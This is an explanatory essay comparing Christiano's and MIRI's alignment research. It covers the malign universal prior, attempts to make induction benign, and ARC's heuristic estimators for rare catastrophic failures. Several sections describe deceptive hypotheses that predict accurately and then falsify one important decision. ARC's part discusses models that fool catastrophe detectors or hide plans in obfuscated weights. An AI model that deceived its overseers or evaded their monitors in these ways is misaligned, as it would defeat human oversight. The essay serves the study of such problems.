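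Christiano gave three examples of problems that the two programmes share. Solomonoff induction and logical inductors have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning. Both programmes have to break thinking into smaller steps, and both need a satisfactory definition of good deliberation. If he was right about induction, an AI built on MIRI's principles would not automatically escape the danger MIRI saw in learning.

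### What Solomonoff induction guarantees

One way to define Solomonoff induction, which *Lambda Calculus Prior* reviews, is to feed random coin flips to a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. The flips spell out a particular program of *K* bits with probability 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability of a series of observations *x* is the total weight of the programs that would produce it:

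M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−K(*p*)), summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

To predict what follows 0101, the predictor compares M(01010) with M(01011). The starting weights are called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses two well-known problems with Solomonoff prediction. Its weights depend on which universal computer one chooses, and no program can calculate them. Defenders answer that versions using different universal computers agree in the long run, and that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these answers are in tension, because the approximations do not always come to agree with each other.

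The method is attractive as an ideal because it comes with a guarantee. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates the observations. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the predictor never gives the whole record a lower probability than that. Whenever the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the record at least halves. This can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the record becomes.

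### The malign-prior argument

In 2016 Christiano argued that this predictor could still be malign, meaning that beings with their own goals could come to control its predictions. Xu worked out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The shortest program for a task may do it in a roundabout way. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks, where the rule doesn't apply, and run it with a single command that treats quoted text as code. If the awkward language had a security feature that ordinary Python lacked, nearly all of the shortest programs would bypass it.

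Suppose someone uses Solomonoff induction to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and her surroundings, or the whole universe from its beginning, and then read out what she types. Simulating the whole universe might take fewer bits, because it probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now, and the prior doesn't penalise long running times. But the program also has to specify which of that universe's countless events to read out, which could take a great many bits. A program might save some of those bits by simulating a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours and report what she types.

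A simple universe with inhabitants may take few bytes to describe. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, and programmers have written its rules in as few as six bytes. Xu guessed that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading out one cell would take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. He thought that the observations available to someone using the prior for an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information. Any program that reproduced them would have to be about that long, which is far longer than his estimate for a universe with inhabitants.

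These inhabitants could work out that their physics was simple and that events in their world therefore affected the prior. If they cared about other universes, they could look for people who use the prior to make decisions and calculate what those people observe. They could then display the same observations at a place in their own world that a short program would be likely to read. Their predictions would be accurate until an important decision came up. At that point they could display whatever would lead to the decision they wanted, such as running a program that serves their goals.

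They would need to predict well only in the cases they care about. Xu guessed that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, where people use a version of the prior that favours them, and about perhaps one decision in a thousand there. Concentrating on those cases could increase their weight by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. The argument depends heavily on these guesses.

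A program that predicts accurately and later deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts accurately, because the deception doesn't have to be written into it. The program only sets up a simple universe, and its inhabitants think of the plan themselves. Inner misalignment in a neural network has the same structure, because training also favours models that fit the past data regardless of why they fit.

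### One error among a million predictions

Suppose the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, a rival containing such a civilisation takes 990, and both fit all the data so far. The rival has 2⁻⁹⁹⁰ / 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much weight as the true hypothesis. If no other program fits, the predictor is 99.9% confident in the rival. More data of the same kind will not change this, because both hypotheses will keep predicting correctly.

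The predictor's operators then ask whether a new program is safe to run. It isn't, but the civilisation in the rival hypothesis wants them to run it and has waited for this question. The predictor predicts with 99.9% confidence that the program is safe. The next observation disproves the rival hypothesis and reduces its weight to zero, so the predictor relies on the true hypothesis from then on, but the operators have already run the program.

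The catastrophic error doesn't violate the guarantee, which allowed up to 1,000 mistakes. The predictor had given the whole record a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁹⁰ just before the question and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ afterwards, so the error used the last ten bits of the allowance. If the predictor had made a million predictions and this was its only mistake, it would have been right 99.9999% of the time.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. This is harmless if they occur at random, since few will coincide with a decision that matters. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, made the same point about learning in general in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He argued that someone can trust a method to predict well on average without trusting it to guide decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary selects them.

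In a 2025 discussion of the argument, one commenter disputed that the guarantee is so weak. He defended a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and noted that it still has a limit on its total error, summed over all the data it will ever see. Another commenter replied that a program with goals could stay well below that limit and wait any length of time before making a false prediction. He said he might pay $400 for an explanation of why the limit ruled this out, but the example shows that the limit alone does not rule it out.

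Logical inductors probably leave a similar gap. Their criterion applies only in the long run, so a price can be badly wrong on a particular day. A trader that got rich on good bets could spend its fortune pushing one important price the wrong way. It would lose its influence once the bet settled, but someone might have acted on the price long before then.

How much this matters depends on whether people can recover from the error. A reviewer of Xu's essay argued that enough data would remove the influence of malign hypotheses, since no program can beat Solomonoff induction in the long run. Christiano replied that the simulated beings could save their false predictions for important decisions on which the predictor gets no feedback. He agreed that the problem would be unimportant if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover. He had already distinguished between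 errors people can recover from and errors they can't when discussing neural networks.

### When the predictor is part of the world

The guarantee also assumes that some program generates the observations. No program can carry out Solomonoff induction, so the assumption can fail in a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor and reacts to it.

Suppose someone has a second copy of the predictor. Before each observation, she uses the copy to find out which bit the original will predict, then produces the other. The original is wrong every time, and guessing by coin flip would do better. No program on the predictor's list describes this world correctly, because such a program would have to compute the predictor's predictions. The limit of *K* errors therefore doesn't apply.

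Few people would set out to defeat a predictor like this, but predictions often affect the events they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause its customers to withdraw their money. Soares and Fallenstein's demand for a theory of an agent inside its world therefore bears directly on whether the agent's predictions are reliable.

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, traced the malign prior to a related cause. In a review of Xu's essay, she argued that an AI is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, can reason well enough to work out what simulators would want, and is "cartesian", meaning that its hypotheses are directly about what it observes and does. She did not think Solomonoff induction itself was really to blame. A cartesian AI with a camera needs both the laws of physics and a rule that says where in the universe the camera is and how light becomes data. The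 true hypothesis needs many bits to specify that rule. Simulators can make their version shorter by putting the same data somewhere easy to describe.

Kosoy expected this problem to affect any sufficiently powerful cartesian AI, including one based on neural networks. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of her theory, doesn't use such rules. She thought it would leave some malign hypotheses in place but remove their enormous advantage. Christiano accepted that it would remove one advantage but doubted this would be enough. He thought ruling out malign hypotheses would basically require an approach based on decision theory.

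Christiano suggested in 2017 that, if the two programmes shared so many difficulties, researchers should concentrate on those instead of on problems such as decision theory and agents that are part of their world. But if Kosoy is right about the cause and Christiano is right about the remedy, the latter problems are part of making induction reliable.

### Whether anyone could carry out the attack

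The argument requires the simulated beings to understand how people in another universe make predictions. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that beings inside a program cannot calculate the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who does. At best they can study people who use a practical substitute. But a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, so it would give little weight to a program that has to simulate an entire universe first.

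A commenter replied that the beings do not need an exact simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can gain influence by guessing how the officials will decide whom to trust, without simulating the whole government. The commenter added that theorists often learn about real systems by studying idealised ones. nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations leave out exactly what matters. For example, a theory of an aircraft's wing will be badly wrong if it ignores the very thin layer of air next to the wing. The expert is a fair example of gaining influence through rough knowledge, but it is less clear that rough knowledge would be enough to reproduce a long record perfectly and then falsify one chosen bit.

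Another critic argued that the beings could not know which events in their world the program reads out, because the output has no effect on anything they can observe. Christiano replied that they could send their message through many likely places at once. Only a tiny fraction of the possible rules for reading out bits would pick up the message, but he thought a far smaller fraction would pick out one particular camera on Earth, as the true hypothesis must.

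Cole Wyeth was sceptical of the argument but partly changed his mind after discussing it with Demski, Kosoy, Garrabrant and others. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that he had trusted the Solomonoff prior to assess evidence properly, so if it gave real weight to being in a simulation, he thought people should too. He came to see that the prior mistakenly treats the fact that a predictor runs on a physical device as a surprise that needs explaining, when any predictor in our universe has to run on one. A universe whose inhabitants deliberately simulate decision-makers would explain it. Wyeth compares this to arguing that because a person is so unlikely to be a conscious being rather than a rock, a conscious creator must have wanted her to exist.

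Christiano reduces the question to whether the physics of the simulators' universe takes more bits to describe than the location of one particular predictor in ours. He could not tell which takes more. The simulators' universe would also have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have a lot of spare computing power, and contain beings who care very much about influencing other universes. Those beings might have to coordinate with rivals in other universes who want different decisions.

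The simulators' influence should also fade with time. A hypothesis in which they intervene has to specify when, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. These moments become rarer as time passes, so the predictor should eventually learn that no intervention is coming. But Wyeth thought that this could take many years, and that the possibility of an intervention could affect its decisions in the meantime. He guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

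Christiano also thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. In the discussion of Xu's essay, he wrote that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is making terrible use of its resources. A well-designed predictor would use that computing power to be smarter itself.

Christiano's 2017 claim does not depend on the civilisation in the story. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that even Solomonoff induction is not essential and that a more general argument can replace it. The comparison with MIRI requires only that a method which ranks hypotheses by length and past accuracy gives no assurance about a single decision, and this follows from the arithmetic. Whether malign hypotheses would dominate the prior is unresolved.

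### Attempts to make induction benign

In 2017 Christiano expected remedies for unreliable induction to work for both programmes. MIRI's researchers might find a way to look inside hypotheses, or learn which kinds fail catastrophically and exclude them, and either could help with neural networks. Conversely, training on deliberately difficult cases, or requiring several models to agree, might make an idealised predictor safer.

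Dai thought this was the wrong way to treat an ideal. If Solomonoff induction has such a fault, he wrote, it is probably not the right definition of good induction, and researchers should look for a better one instead of patching it. He compared it with causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes and so recommends defecting against an exact copy of oneself. Dai preferred replacing that theory to adding special rules for such cases. The replacement he favoured was updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations.

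Christiano later came close to this position. He argued that agents inside a universal prior can take it over because their estimates of what is likely are better than the prior's. They know, for example, that they exist and that their decisions matter, which rules out most programs. He had looked for ways to work with a bad prior, but became more interested in giving the system a good one from the start, so that no agent inside it could do better. He meant this to apply to neural networks too, since he thought they implicitly start from the wrong prior.

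Taylor had already looked for a better definition and found it hard. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) came out of her conversations with Christiano, Garrabrant and Andrew Critch, another MIRI researcher. In her example, people want to know what someone in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. They give a predictor everything their sensor has recorded so far and ask it to predict the bits the person will eventually produce.

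She first considered a predictor that models itself as a physical object and estimates which of the predictors in the universe it might be. This would remove the simulators' advantage in describing where the predictor is. But aliens could build many predictors and feed each of them the same record, followed by a message of their own. If most predictors with that record belonged to aliens, the people's predictor would predict the aliens' message. Recognising and ignoring simulations would not help either, because aliens with spare galaxies could use real planets as "zoos" that resemble the Earth.

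Taylor then considered giving more weight to predictors whose answers affect a large part of the universe. An Earth in a zoo has less influence than one free to spread into space. But the designers would have to know which parts matter before they had a reliable way to learn about the universe. If they overvalued some region, aliens could give their zoos access to it. Taylor was pessimistic about getting this right, and said that Christiano was too.

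Her last idea was to penalise programs that take a long time to run. This should favour a hypothesis about the person in the room over one about a universe full of aliens. But a hypothesis doesn't have to simulate the aliens step by step. It can instead reason about how likely it is that the Earth is in a zoo, which can be both short and fast. The most hopeful case she mentioned was a neural network that never reuses its weights. It has to learn every step of a calculation separately, so extra thinking adds greatly to what it must learn, and Christiano thought such networks were probably benign.

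A commenter questioned whether a hypothesis about a zoo would ever get more weight than one about an ordinary Earth. Taylor's examples show that none of the definitions of good induction she tried gave a reason to rule this out, but they don't show that it would happen.

Demski thought that researchers had become too absorbed in particular stories about how training produces a misaligned model. If someone blocked one story, there would still be no argument that the model was safe, and he saw this as the whole problem. He wanted to define the problem formally and find out why the obvious solutions fail.

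The most obvious solution is to prefer short hypotheses, but this only works if a malign hypothesis needs extra bits to describe its goal and its ability to plan. If the data come from a world with people in it, every good hypothesis already has to describe goals and planning. A penalty for long running times would have to be very severe to exclude something that thinks like a human, because a human brain uses at most a fixed amount of processing for each thing it says. A malign program could also spread a long calculation over the years that, say, an AI traffic-control system is in use.

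Demski also discussed a method in which the predictor keeps a list of hypotheses, such as every one with a probability above 0.01%, and predicts only when they all agree. Otherwise, it asks people for the answer. If at least one hypothesis on the list is both accurate and benign, the malign ones can make the predictor ask but can never cause a false prediction.

In the example with the 990-bit rival, the true hypothesis has about 0.1% of the weight, so it would be on the list and would prevent the catastrophic prediction. But if the rival were 14 bits shorter instead of ten, the true hypothesis would have only 0.006% of the weight and would drop off the list. Under Xu's guesses, the simulated beings would have an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Lowering the threshold enough to handle that could add a huge number of hypotheses to the list, and the predictor might ask for help constantly. The method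 also needs people who can supply the answer, which is the difficulty that led Christiano to amplification.

This is essentially the unanimous vote that Christiano had suggested borrowing from machine learning. It supports his claim that the two programmes face the same problem, because the same remedy applies to both and fails in the same way when all the hypotheses or models share a fault.

### Whether a theory of agents would solve amplification

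In his second example, about breaking down thought, Christiano claimed that anyone who solved agent foundations would "definitely solve capability amplification, but not the other way around". Amplification needs steps a person can carry out, while MIRI's steps must be simple enough for transistors. A person can do anything a transistor can, only more slowly. H and her assistants could therefore work together by following a complete set of instructions for transistors.

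The reverse does not hold, because H can use her judgement at each step. She can decide that a neighbourhood matters more than a faster train without being able to write down how she decided. MIRI would have to specify every such response in advance. Christiano acknowledged that, in return, MIRI's researchers would have better grounds for believing that the steps would work and remain aligned.

Dai didn't see how H could use MIRI's solution. It might involve searching through all possible actions in a certain way and choosing the one that scores best by her utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much she wants it, but she has no such function. A theory that lets an agent with clearly defined values keep them as it improves itself is little help in working out how a group of people who don't fully know their own values should divide up a task.

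The disagreement depends on what counts as solving agent foundations. If only the four HRAD problems are solved, Dai's objection succeeds, because MIRI treated the specification of human values as a separate problem. H would have an excellent method for pursuing any goal but still wouldn't know which goal to give it.

If the solution includes a goal that H would endorse, Christiano's claim is formally correct. But amplification would then be unnecessary, because the aligned program could run on a computer. Using people to carry out its steps would also be absurdly inefficient and prone to error. If the program took a trillion steps and people made one mistake per billion, they would get about 1,000 steps wrong.

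Dai also brought up efficiency. In MIRI's plan, as he understood it, an aligned AI would not have to match every rival at every task, whereas Christiano wanted amplification to do so. Christiano answered that the steps in MIRI's plan would still have to be efficient enough to give its AI a decisive advantage. He said he would prefer an AI that could compete with unaligned ones, but that his approach didn't strictly require it. Comparing the two approaches fairly would mean judging how hard it is to reach the same goal with each.

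The claim is more useful as a comparison of difficulty. If both start with the same goal, anyone who doubts that people can divide up thinking safely should also doubt that MIRI could do it in steps a machine can follow. The comparison does not imply that progress on HRAD would help H with her work.

### Defining good deliberation

On the third example, Dai largely agreed with Christiano. MIRI's best-known account of what an AI should ultimately aim for was Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Christiano had given concrete definitions of deliberation, and critics had publicly debated whether those definitions captured human values. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's idea had escaped such criticism only because it was too vague, and that anyone who tried to make it precise would have to follow much the same path as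 he had. Dai replied that he and others had criticised it for being vague and very hard to define, but he accepted that the two approaches faced similar difficulties.

A precise definition of good deliberation may also depend on reliable induction. One could define it as whatever a thoughtful person would conclude after a year alone in a comfortable room, and ask an ideal predictor for that conclusion. This is almost the same as Taylor's example, in which the aliens try to replace the person's conclusion with their own message.

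An AI could instead learn what people value by watching them. A commenter on Taylor's post suggested that the AI do this while giving little weight to periods when its hypotheses disagree about how its teacher will behave. Since malign hypotheses would probably agree with the true one until some later date, the AI could still learn the teacher's short-term goals. But the commenter acknowledged that anyone who can corrupt the AI's predictions about its teacher can also corrupt the values it learns. Taylor agreed that learning from a teacher only moves the problem to another level. She thought the suggestion was decent if people were content for the AI to learn only these goals and used the approach as a first step towards something better.

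## Predicting a trained network's failures from its weights

A neural network that has passed a million tests is like a hypothesis that has fitted a million observations. The tests show that the network rarely fails, but not what it will do on the input that matters most. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, wants to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it will fail, without assuming that it will keep behaving as it has so far.

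On its website, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it expects modern machine learning to cause severe misalignment if developers scale it up far enough. ALBA relied on people and their AI assistants to judge a model's behavior, whereas ARC hopes to calculate that behavior. Most of ARC's work is mathematics about simple networks and other computations.

### From latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

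ARC began with a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report information it has but does not reveal in its outputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict footage of a quiet bank, even though it represents the burglar internally. The visitor thought this made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on existing models.

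The model predicts the same footage whether the bank is safe or the burglar has fooled the camera, but for different reasons. Telling the two cases apart would require a formal account of why a model produces an output. Mathematical proof is too strict a standard, since nobody can prove much about a large network, so ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which support a best guess without proving it.

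The presumption of independence is the rule of treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes its main example from number theory. A whole number near a billion has about a 1 in 21 chance of being prime. If the primality of *x* is unrelated to that of *x* + 2, both are prime about once in 430 times. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%, but nobody has proved the corrected estimate. The same argument fails badly for *x* and *x* + 1, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

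ARC wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would apply this rule to any quantity and revise its estimate as it received new arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate reaches the true answer, 78.

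Defining a reasonable estimator in general was harder. Christiano and Hilton's group proposed that it should not be able to predict its own errors, and tried to turn this into a checkable condition. In one problem, finding a simple estimator that met the condition was at least as hard as a class of counting problems that computer scientists consider intractable. In another, an estimator that met it sometimes gave negative answers for a quantity that had to be positive. The group concluded that this way of formalizing the idea was unlikely to succeed.

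ARC then adopted a more practical standard, asking whether an estimator could do at least as well as random testing with the same amount of computation.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. The chance that a million random tests include at least one such input is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.1%. If people used the model a billion times a day, they could expect about one catastrophe a day.

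Testers can search for dangerous inputs instead of drawing them at random, but they may be unable to find some of them. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman imagines a model that behaves harmfully only when it is given the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factorised. No tester could produce that input, but someone who understood the model's weights might still find the behaviour.

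Neyman also shows how knowing a model's structure can replace many tests. Suppose a program that checks for catastrophes raises the alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ random tests, while measuring the conditions separately would take about three million in total.

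The estimate can be far too low if the three conditions aren't independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A deceptive model could easily produce this pattern, since a single plan might bring about all three. An estimator meant to catch deception therefore has to determine from the weights whether the conditions are connected.

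### The Liouville example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimator mechanistic if it works from the structure of a computation instead of generalising from examples of its output. The term has no formal definition. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), Mike Winer gives the working rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole model or in its parts.

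Winer illustrates it with the Liouville function, λ, which equals +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 gives +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gives −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) after computing it for only 1,000 of them.

Suppose that 516 of the 1,000 values are +1 and 484 are −1, so they add up to 32. The two methods use the same sum differently:

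Sampling: 32 / 1,000 = 0.032

Mechanistic: 32 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000003

Sampling treats the numbers it has checked as representative of the rest. Its typical error is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The mechanistic estimator starts from a guess of zero and adjusts it only to account for the numbers it has checked. If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, away from zero. The mechanistic estimate is therefore about a thousand times more accurate.

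This relies on two assumptions, that λ is +1 about half the time and that knowing its value at one number doesn't help predict its value at another. Mathematicians have proved the first. Winer writes that the second is unproven but would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the primes. Taken literally, the second assumption is too strong, because multiplying a number by 4 adds two prime factors, so λ(4*i*) always equals λ(*i*). The estimate needs only the weaker assumption that such connections do not add up to a noticeable imbalance.

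The method fails badly when the independence assumption is badly wrong. Neyman considers a function that returns 1 on all 100 inputs someone checks, although a simple argument suggested its average was 0. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bits in an input, because it was given no argument that the other outputs are similar. If the function always returns 1, sampling is right and the mechanistic estimator is badly wrong until someone supplies the reason for the pattern.

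ARC accepts this drawback because the same rule helps guard against deception. Under the rule, good behavior in a million tests is not enough to trust a model, because those tests provide almost no evidence about its behavior on the remaining inputs. But the estimator is useful only if someone can explain how the model behaves on those inputs.

### The matching sampling principle

Neyman's principle is the conjecture that such explanations exist. For every kind of network there should be a mechanistic estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation about as long as the weights themselves. Given the explanation and enough time for *N* runs of the network, the estimator's squared error should be no greater than the average squared error from *N* random tests:

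error² ≤ variance of the output / *N*

As it stands, this is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could simply state the answer. Neyman therefore requires one explanation to help with a whole family of questions about the network, and requires only that the error be low on average over those questions. Like the guarantee for Solomonoff induction, this allows a large error in a particular case.

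His argument for the conjecture is that large discrepancies have causes. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input, and a simple calculation gives a 50% chance that it outputs 1, when the true figure is 49%. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, this can't be a coincidence. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Detecting the difference by ordinary sampling takes about 10,000 tests, but an estimator that uses the fact that only ten bits matter can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations.

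Even if the conjecture is true, matching sampling is a low standard for very rare failures. For the model that fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30 times the failure rate. A program that always answered "zero" would be wrong by only 10⁻⁹. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point about a lock that opens for a single combination, where guessing zero is extremely accurate in absolute terms. With the computation needed for a million tests, an estimator could meet ARC's standard without helping us judge whether the model is safe.

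Neyman replies that an estimator that matches sampling on every network should do far better on trained ones, because training gives them so much structure. The application to safety depends on this expectation, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the principle.

### From monitoring training to preventing catastrophe

According to Winer, ARC plans to monitor a model's training, detect structure as it appears in the weights, and turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would combine this advice with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to minimize this estimate, perhaps without ever having seen the model fail.

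Watching training matters because the finished weights may be unreadable. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights hid a plan this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless. But an observer could record each piece of structure as it formed during training.

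This could also keep the estimator as well informed as the model. Suppose the model discovers that a new chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. The discovery would become part of the estimator's advice, so the estimated risk of catastrophe could reflect it even if no human knew the chemistry. Informed oversight had a similar purpose in ALBA.

Neyman does not expect people to understand the advice. It could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, so long as an algorithm can use it. Soares's deconfusion, by contrast, was meant for human developers. If producing the advice took as long as training the model, the total time would double. Neyman considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, though a developer in a close race might not.

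### What ARC has shown for random networks

ARC had already tried using a model's internals to estimate low probabilities. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton describes methods that beat naive sampling and says the team later moved to theory about simpler networks with random weights. ARC has its clearest results on those simpler networks.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running any through it. Christiano was one of its senior authors. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple function to them.

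Their algorithm summarizes the values in each layer with statistics and uses these to estimate the next layer's statistics. The simplest version keeps little more than averages, while more precise versions also track how two, three or four values vary together. For example, a small logic circuit might output 1 when "A and B" and "B and C" are both true, where each letter is independently true half the time. Each pair is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying gives 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because both pairs contain B. A version that tracks how the two pairs vary together can correct this error.

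For a network with *n* units in each layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to only *n*/ε² if the depth is fixed, the target error is small enough and the function applied in each layer is a polynomial. They also tested it on networks with 256 units per layer and a more common function. For the same computation, it did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

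The results for rare outputs are closer to ARC's purpose. With about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It kept its advantage over the other methods for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. This is good evidence that analysing weights can reveal events that a comparable number of tests would almost certainly miss, at least in untrained networks.

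The results were less impressive when Wu and colleagues used the method for training. They trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by minimising the estimated difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. They suggested that the estimates become less reliable once training has made the weights less random.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that its methods also break down as networks get deeper, and offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements. It expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. However, one contestant reported in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) that a mixture of three parts propagation to one part sampling did better than either alone on networks with 16 hidden layers. This single unreviewed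 entry suggests that sampling can still improve current methods, though it does not refute ARC's expectation about the best possible algorithms.

### What is missing

The largest gap is between random networks and trained ones. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers it used are enough to reproduce every weight. That description is very short, but recovering the weights from it means repeating all of the training. ARC suspects that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. Winer concedes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". In November 2025 Neyman reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, on two-layer networks in which training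 changes only the second layer.

The estimator also needs a description of the inputs a model will receive. Winer is willing to learn this from samples, since nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. He argues that training may have shaped a model to look good or even to fool its overseers, but that nothing has shaped the world's data in that way, except where people deliberately plant misleading data. ARC has spent very little time on the problem, though Winer thinks it now consists of well-defined technical questions.

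Even a perfect estimate would be of little use if the program that detects catastrophes were easy to fool. Training a model to avoid triggering that program could teach it to do harm the program misses. ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason, such as a burglar having tampered with the camera. Winer writes that he can't begin to explain how this would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either.

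He lists anomaly detection as optional, but Neyman presents it as ARC's way to handle a model that outsmarts the catastrophe detector. The plan therefore seems to need either anomaly detection or some other way to make the detector reliable. ARC has therefore made most of its progress on estimating how often an alarm will sound, and much less on its original 2021 problem of whether the alarm can detect what the model knows.

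ARC also lacks a goal to train towards. Its method needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the states of the world they lead to. Winer favours an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The score would have to reward actions that make the world better by that person's eventual judgement, but not actions that influence the judgement. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. It is close to the problem of defining good deliberation, which Christiano thought his approach and MIRI's shared.

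### The relation to logical uncertainty

ARC's work, like MIRI's on logical uncertainty, assigns probabilities to facts that nobody has calculated yet, such as distant digits of pi. Researchers in both programmes also want a reasoner to trust its better-informed future self. In the square-root example, an estimator whose current estimate is 90.5 should expect its next estimate to be 90.5 on average, even though the next proof lowers it to 90.

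A logical inductor bases its probabilities on what has predicted well in the past, whereas a heuristic estimator bases them on the arguments it has received. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that seeing their argument for the twin prime conjecture would not automatically make existing systems for logical uncertainty more confident in it. Those systems would have to learn from experience that arguments of this kind tend to predict well.

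An estimator that gives no credit for past success is vulnerable to misleading arguments, though not to a trader that saves its winnings for one disastrous bet. Suppose we estimate the sum of three numbers, each of which is +1 or −1. The first is +1 and the others are −1, so the true sum is −1. A valid proof that the first number is +1 moves the estimate from 0 to 1, further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expected that anyone who searched for misleading arguments would usually find some. ARC's plan therefore depends on whatever process selects the explanations during training, and Neyman does not require the estimator to be able to verify those explanations.

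ARC's work resembles MIRI's, but this does not show that it grew out of MIRI's, and ARC's own accounts of its history do not say that it did. Winer traces the matching sampling principle to heuristic estimation. The 2022 paper names a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao as the most similar earlier work, and Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes its chapter on the subject as a continuation of that paper. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2024 that logical induction resembles their work but uses inductive reasoning, whereas they wanted deductive reasoning. Neyman cites an essay by Yudkowsky for a similar point about randomised algorithms but does not present it as the origin of the principle.

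Christiano had worked on logical uncertainty himself by 2014, so some influence is possible. The 2022 paper suggests that formal accounts of inductive reasoning, like MIRI's, might help researchers decide what standards a heuristic estimator should meet, though those accounts would not provide the estimator.

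## How far success in one approach would make the other unnecessary

MIRI's results are useful to Christiano's research if formal accounts of reasoning can help ARC decide what its estimators should achieve. But those results would lose much of their value if ARC, or anyone else working on learned systems, solved alignment without them. One way to find out which effect is larger is to compare how much MIRI's programme adds when Christiano's is also pursued with how much it adds when Christiano's is not.

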